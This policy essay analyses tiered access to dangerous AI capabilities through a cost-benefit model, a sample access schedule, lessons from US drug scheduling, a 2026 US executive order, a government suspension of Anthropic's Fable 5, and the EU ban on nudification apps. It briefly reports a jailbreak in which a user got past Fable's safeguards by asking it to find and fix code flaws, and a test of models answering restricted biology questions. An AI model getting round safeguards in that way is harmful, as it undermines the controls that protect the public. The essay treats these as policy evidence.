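None of these methods shows when the benefits of a stricter tier exceed its costs. A simple model can compare them:

Value = N[(1 − p)sB − pf(1 − σ)H − c]

- N is the number of people who want the capability, and p is the share of them who are malicious.
- s and f are the shares of honest and malicious users whom the tier admits.
- B is the benefit from each honest user admitted.
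- H is the average harm from each malicious user admitted who couldn't have got the capability elsewhere.
- σ (sigma) is the share of malicious users who could get it elsewhere.
- c is the cost of checking, per user.

The first part of the formula is the benefit from honest users. The second is the harm the tier fails to prevent. This excludes harm from attackers who had another source for the capability, because admitting them doesn't add to the total harm.

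Suppose that 100,000 people want a capability, one in 1,000 is malicious, each honest user gains $100, and half the malicious users have another source. These numbers are invented, as are those for the tiers:

| Tier | Honest users admitted | Malicious users admitted | Cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Identity check | 90% | 30% | $2 |
| Credentials | 40% | 5% | $20 |
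| Ban | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If each malicious user would do $200,000 of harm, the identity check is worth 100,000 × ($89.91 − $30 − $2), or about $5.79 million. The next table shows the value of every tier, in millions of dollars, as the harm per malicious user rises.

| Harm per malicious user | Open | Identity check | Credentials | Ban | Best tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 8.99 | 8.49 | 1.95 | 0 | Open |
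| $200,000 | −0.01 | 5.79 | 1.50 | 0 | Identity check |
| $600,000 | −20.01 | −0.21 | 0.50 | 0 | Credentials |
| $2 million | −90.01 | −21.21 | −3.00 | 0 | Ban |

Credentials are best only when the harm is between about $544,000 and $798,000, because requiring them turns away 60% of honest users and costs ten times as much as the identity check. If the 40% who got through accounted for 80% of the benefit, that range would widen to between about $224,000 and $2.4 million. A developer should therefore design the credential check so that working professionals can pass it easily.

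Substitution can change the best tier as much as harm does. At $2 million of harm, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.95 changes the choice from the ban to the identity check, because only a tenth as many attackers depend on this source. This has the same effect as cutting the harm tenfold.

σ is difficult to measure. In the test by Marshall and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted biology questions, or 95%. σ could be much lower than 0.95, because the test measured whether a model gave the requested information, not whether that information was correct or enough to help an attacker.

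A high σ can also be a poor reason to loosen a tier. Suppose two companies offer the same capability, and each keeps it open because attackers could switch to the other's version. Each is right that restricting it alone would do little to stop attackers, but if both restricted it, they might have no alternative. A shared schedule should therefore estimate σ from sources that no participating company controls, such as open-weight models.

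### Where the model fails

Nobody knows p, the share of users who are malicious, and the model's recommendation is very sensitive to it. Assuming each malicious user causes $200,000 of harm, the recommendation is open access if one user in 10,000 is malicious, an identity check if one in 1,000 is, and a ban if one in 100 is. Different experts could find any of these estimates reasonable.

Using averages also puts rare catastrophes on a par with ordinary crimes. A one-in-a-million chance of causing $200 billion of damage has the same average harm as a certain theft of $200,000. In the example, the identity check admits 15 malicious users who have no other source. That means either $3 million of thefts or a 15-in-a-million chance of disaster, and society might reasonably pay far more to avoid the disaster. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, and if it were one in 100,000 for each attacker,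 the average harm would be $2 million and a ban would be the best option under the model. For capabilities that could cause mass deaths, the worst case is a better guide than the average.

Attackers adapt too. If they learn to buy verified accounts, the share who pass the identity check might rise from 30% to 90%. At $200,000 of harm, the check would then do slightly more damage than good, and credentials would become the best tier. The value of σ also tends to rise as open-weight models catch up. The calculation is therefore most useful for showing which estimate matters most, and a developer would need to repeat it as the estimates change.

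### A sample schedule

Specialised biological tools are easier to schedule than chatbots because each does a narrow range of work. Their safety also depends more on checking users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models can't assess intent or refuse a request, so most of the protection has to come from outside the model.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four risk levels and sets looser requirements for using a tool on its host's servers than for downloading it. Its example of a medium-risk tool redesigns a virus used in gene therapy so that the virus evades existing immunity. To use it on the host's servers, people would need a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To download it, they would also need to pass a stronger identity check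 and show evidence that they belong to the scientific community.

In early 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published the framework, was still planning a platform to demonstrate it. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers for its own platform.

The schedule below uses the four tiers of the basic proposal and shows how the entries might look.

| Capability | Tier | Extra proof or control | Reason to review the tier |
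|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how viruses and vaccines work | Open | None | Tests show that the answers substantially help attackers |
| Cloning a real person's voice | Identified | The speaker's recorded consent | Complaints from people whose voices were copied |
| Designing proteins with a medium-risk tool on the host's servers | Identified | Link to a relevant institution, and comparison of designs with the stated purpose | New laboratory data make the tool much more capable |
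| Writing working attacks on someone else's software | Credentialed | The owner's permission and a named contact | An open-weight model does the job equally well |
| Helping to make a pandemic virus spread more easily | Closed | No proof is enough | A fixed date, with published reasons for any change |

Voice cloning is in a fairly loose tier because free software can already do it. The protein tool would move to Credentialed if users could download it, since the host could no longer monitor how it is used. Marshall and colleagues would let specially vetted biosecurity experts send the most dangerous kinds of request, to find out what a model can still do after developers add safeguards. The schedule could allow this testing without creating a tier that other users could apply for.

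Each entry also needs a definition that different people would apply the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define their own five levels of pathogen data. They expect a board of experts to replace it with specific viral families, types of data and quantities. An AI schedule could attach sample questions to each entry, some just inside the boundary and some just outside.

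### Capabilities that nobody has classified

New models will have capabilities that the schedule doesn't mention. Bloomfield and colleagues leave any data they don't list unrestricted, as drug law mostly does with new substances. Wybitul would refuse dual-use requests by default until the user had the right clearance. Leaving everything unlisted open is risky in virology, while refusing by default could block a great deal of harmless work in fields where no one expects serious harm. A schedule could combine the two approaches:

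1. **Outside the listed fields, new capabilities are open.** A new way to edit photographs of landscapes would need no approval.
2. **Inside a listed field, a new capability takes the tier of its closest relative for 90 days.** Reviewers must then confirm the tier or choose another. If they miss the deadline, the capability drops one tier, unless it is in Closed.
3. **The strictest relevant tier applies to a combined task.** If a series of requests adds up to a listed capability, the host treats the series as one request.
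4. **Users can appeal, and reviewers must answer by a fixed date.** Bloomfield and colleagues want this for pathogen data because NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and researchers have little chance of appealing.
5. **An emergency can loosen a tier.** Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because health agencies need to share it quickly. For AI, the exception should cover work such as designing tests and vaccines, but not help with making the pathogen spread more easily.

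## Who should decide what goes in which tier?

Someone needs the authority to decide appeals, enforce deadlines and grant emergency exceptions under that schedule. That could be the developer, a government agency, an independent certifier that tests models for others, or a legislature that writes the tiers into law.

| Decider | What it knows | How fast it moves | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
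| Developer | Most about its own model and users, little about rivals' models or secret intelligence | Days to months | Investors and customers |
| Government agency | Intelligence about attackers and results from several companies, but it relies on developers for access | Hours to decades, depending on the procedure | The president or a minister, and the courts |
| Independent certifier | How models compare on the same tests, if developers let it in | Probably weeks or months per model | Whoever pays or accredits it |
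| Legislature | What voters will accept, with little technical detail | Usually years | Voters |

OpenAI could hold Astra back as soon as its own tests found a serious risk, whereas Congress took more than seven years to make the DEA's emergency order on fentanyl-related substances permanent. A developer can act faster than a legislature, but it has a conflict of interest because it writes the tiers, sells the access and supplies the evidence of risk.

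A certifier could test every company's models with the same questions, as Marshall and colleagues did in biology. But if developers choose and pay their own certifiers, lenient ones will win the most business. Funding certifiers through a levy on all developers, and having a regulator assign them, would weaken the incentive to be lenient.

### Three problems of drug regulation

Lawrence and Pozen trace much of the failure of American drug law to three problems that its design ignores. (Lawrence was a senior adviser at the DEA from 2022 to 2023.)

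The best known, which they call the prohibition problem, is that bans on popular drugs tend to backfire, because dependent users keep buying and dealers turn to stronger products that are easier to smuggle. Their example is the move from prescription opioids to heroin and then fentanyl, as opioid deaths rose from more than 20,000 a year in the late 2000s to nearly 80,000 in 2023. A ban can still work before a mass market exists. The DEA nearly ended use of the sedative methaqualone, sold as Quaalude, soon after it became a club drug in the 1970s, partly because people could still get safer sedatives such as Valium.

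The problem with pharmaceuticals is industry influence. A habit-forming product creates its own future demand, and a patent lets one firm keep most of the profit that its lobbying and advertising generate. Purdue gave out starter coupons for OxyContin, hired former DEA officials, ghostwrote research and funded groups that looked like grassroots campaigns.

The pluralism problem is that drug policy involves conflicts of values that experts can't settle. Scientists can estimate how often a drug kills, though even that depends on the dose, the purity and the surroundings. Their training doesn't equip them to judge how much pleasure, creativity or religious experience should count against those deaths. The Controlled Substances Act counts only medical benefits, which in effect values the other benefits at zero. The Environmental Protection Agency has included recreation and beauty in its cost-benefit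 analyses for years.

Solving one problem can make another worse. Legalising a drug to avoid the harms of a ban gives companies a new market to exploit. Giving the decision to experts insulated from those companies leaves a question of values to people with no special authority over it.

### Taking the decision away from the DEA

Lawrence and Pozen would keep the drug schedules. A rule for a whole schedule affects many drugs, so more groups have a reason to take part in the rulemaking and no single firm dominates. When the DEA proposed new rules on suspicious orders in 2020, it heard from Pfizer, pharmacists and public health students. Rules for a single substance are easier to capture. In 2018 Congress wrote separate rules for hemp and accidentally legalised intoxicating products made from it. The industry that grew up selling these products then defended their legality for years.

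They would, however, take scheduling away from the DEA, which enforces the criminal bans and so has a budgetary reason to keep them. They would give the power to a politically accountable official, preferably the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who would make the decisions personally instead of delegating them. The official would weigh social and recreational benefits and the costs of enforcement, perhaps with advice from randomly chosen citizens.

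Two new schedules would fill the gap between prohibition and the open market. Schedule A would let non-profit or government programmes offer supervised use of drugs such as heroin. Schedule B would make drugs such as marijuana legal to sell, but sellers would have to accept limits on advertising, product design and lobbying.

Gillespie and Oliva, in *Institutional Design, Drug Policy, and the Limits of Abstraction*, agree that a health agency would be better suited to scheduling than a police agency. But they trust experts more, and note that the FDA already weighs benefits and uses evidence from outside clinical trials. They also find the current criteria circular. The DEA treats diversion and use without medical advice as signs that a drug has potential for abuse, but scheduling a drug makes both more likely because it cuts off the legal supply.

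Gillespie and Oliva mainly doubt the value of adding schedules, arguing that reform changes little unless it changes who has final authority, the standard of evidence or the default towards enforcement. Lawrence and Pozen cite a 2008 law requiring a special registration for telemedicine as a precedent for Schedule A. Gillespie and Oliva reply that, 18 years later, the registration still doesn't exist in practice because the DEA has resisted creating it. This is a strong argument against relying on new categories alone, but a weaker one against the rest of the proposal, which would also move the final authority.

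### Which problems recur in AI

Restricting AI capabilities raises a milder form of the prohibition problem. Few people depend on exploit code the way some depend on opioids, so many casual users will accept a refusal, but determined users can move to a model with no safeguards and no logs. The methaqualone case, like the triplicate forms, suggests acting before many people rely on a capability. It also gives a reason to leave them a safer substitute, which Fable partly does when it passes a blocked question to a weaker model.

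Industry influence is a bigger problem. Purdue had to ghostwrite studies to shape the evidence about its drug, whereas an AI developer produces most of the early evidence itself because nobody else has the model. Developers don't always slant this evidence in their favour. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra Critical and delayed it, at some commercial cost. But outsiders would find it hard to tell if a developer had decided not to run a test.

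The value conflicts in drug scheduling recur almost unchanged in AI access tiers. Specialists can estimate how much a virology tool would help an attacker, but they have no special authority to decide how many vaccine researchers a tier may turn away to stop one attacker.

AI also has far fewer companies than the drug trade, so a rule about one model is in practice a rule about one company. Scheduling capabilities instead of models would restore some of the protection that Lawrence and Pozen see in broad categories. A rule on writing exploits would bind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none of them could easily lobby for an exception that its rivals didn't share.

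### American control without a licensing law

In 2026 the US government began to influence who gets access to the strongest models, although no law sets up tiers. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order requires security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold.

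Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under one clause it cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft allowed 90 days of government access. The White House called off the signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. The president signed the version with the 30-day limit 12 days later.

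On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, in which a user asked Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them. Anthropic was defending its own product, but its account suggests that the government acted on thin evidence.

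Around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. The department reserved the right to require a licence again, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had trained new classifiers that it said would block the reported technique 99.9% of the time. CyberScoop reports that the company expected them to flag more harmless coding work.

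On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted this as the best way to reach a wider release but said it should not become the long-term default.

### Is this licensing?

Critics who disagree about much else say that the system is not truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as the start of an involuntary system of approval before release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only" and notes that the administration reportedly finished it in early August without publishing it. In early November, officials were still refusing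 to release information about it.

However, the order disclaims licensing, and a developer can legally decline to take part. Just Security adds that the administration couldn't have required permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether even the export rules apply to a hosted model. Those rules control the release of technology to foreigners, and an answer that the model hasn't yet written is hard to describe as released.

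These legal doubts didn't keep Fable online. If an official can withdraw a product in an afternoon, the company has good reason to accept a "voluntary" review, because it can lose more customers during a lawsuit than it would by complying. The arrangement works much like licensing, but without the protections that a licensing law could provide, such as a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal. Even the DEA's emergency orders require 30 days' notice and expire.

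The episode also tests the case for political accountability. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that the feud mattered more than the jailbreak. Nobody has proved that, but it is hard to rule out because the administration's reasons are secret. Lawrence and Pozen want an official who answers to the president, but they also assume formal hearings and rules that cover many products at once. Without those, the official may act on a grudge.

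### Europe's ban by statute

The European Union has used legislation for one narrow capability. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude ones. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers added the ban through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, so companies had about four months to comply.

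This is the closest thing in force to a Schedule I for a generative capability. A user can't get access to a banned app by showing a passport or a professional certificate. The comparison isn't exact, because an agency can change what is on Schedule I, whereas here the legislature itself named the capability.

A legislature is well suited to this case. The harm is easy to describe, and hardly anyone defends the practice, so lawmakers didn't have to weigh the harm against a large legitimate use. They would find it much harder to define dangerous virology in a statute and keep the definition up to date. A ban on apps can't reach every copy of an image generator on a private computer. The ban may work like Britain's ban on psychoactive substances, which closed the shops that sold them, while street dealers kept selling them.

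The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A legislature can therefore ban one capability while delaying much broader controls, and both choices are public.

### Dividing the decision

The legislature, an agency, certifiers and developers should share the decision. The legislature could define the tiers, the criteria and the right of appeal, and close access to the few capabilities that almost nobody wants to defend. The agency could place every other capability in a tier by a fixed date and publish its reasons. It would also assign certifiers to check the developers' evidence. Developers would run the daily checks and could tighten access immediately, but would need the agency's consent to loosen it in the strictest tiers.

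The agency would need people who understand both biology and computer security, and shouldn't consist only of people whose job is to stop attacks. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it faces few consequences for turning away too many honest researchers. The DEA has a similar bias towards control.

### Privacy, exclusion, incumbents and appeals

**Verification creates records that governments and criminals may want.** Anthropic has required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable, so monitoring already affects people who never apply for a restricted tier. The ban on foreign users went further, because a company can't exclude foreigners without checking every user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need such controls.

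An outside identity service could reduce the intrusion by telling the developer only that a user qualifies. The law could also set dates for deleting the logs and require police to get a court order before seeing them. These limits would make it harder to catch someone who spreads a project over several months. That trade-off is reasonable for most tiers, but longer records may be worth keeping for work with dangerous pathogens.

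**Independent and foreign researchers lose out.** An independent penetration tester can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, and the first organisations to regain Mythos were all American. Universities or professional bodies could sponsor people without an employer, if somebody audited the sponsors. Nationality is a crude test of danger. Even the select agent programme bars people by citizenship only if they come from countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, and an AI schedule could be at least as precise.

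Broad exclusions also give governments that fear a sudden cut-off a reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. RANE warns that the American limits could help Chinese competitors for this reason. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) treats the American measures as a question of AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to use AI without depending on a foreign power.

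**Tiers can entrench the largest companies.** These companies can afford staff to deal with officials, and under the June order they help choose the partners who get early access. A security firm that isn't chosen has to compete with rivals that have better tools. Publishing the admission criteria would help, as would limiting the tiers to dangerous capabilities, which most small developers' models lack. Conditions on lobbying, like those in Schedule B, could limit the influence of the companies still covered.

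Developers of open-weight models are harder to accommodate because they can't check who uses a model once it has been downloaded. A strict tier would therefore favour companies that host their models, which is a good reason not to let those companies define it.

**A refusal may come without reasons or appeal.** The June order creates no right enforceable in court. The James Madison Institute fears that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue could extract concessions, including over what models may say. A statute could make the schedule's deadlines and appeals binding, require written reasons and send each appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. A judge could examine classified evidence in private. The agency could publish the standard it tests for but keep the test questions secret to prevent cheating.

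Anthropic wants the government's power to block models to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Private developers should meet the same standard when they restrict access, because a penetration tester whom Anthropic turns away has as much reason to want it from Anthropic as Anthropic has to want it from the government.
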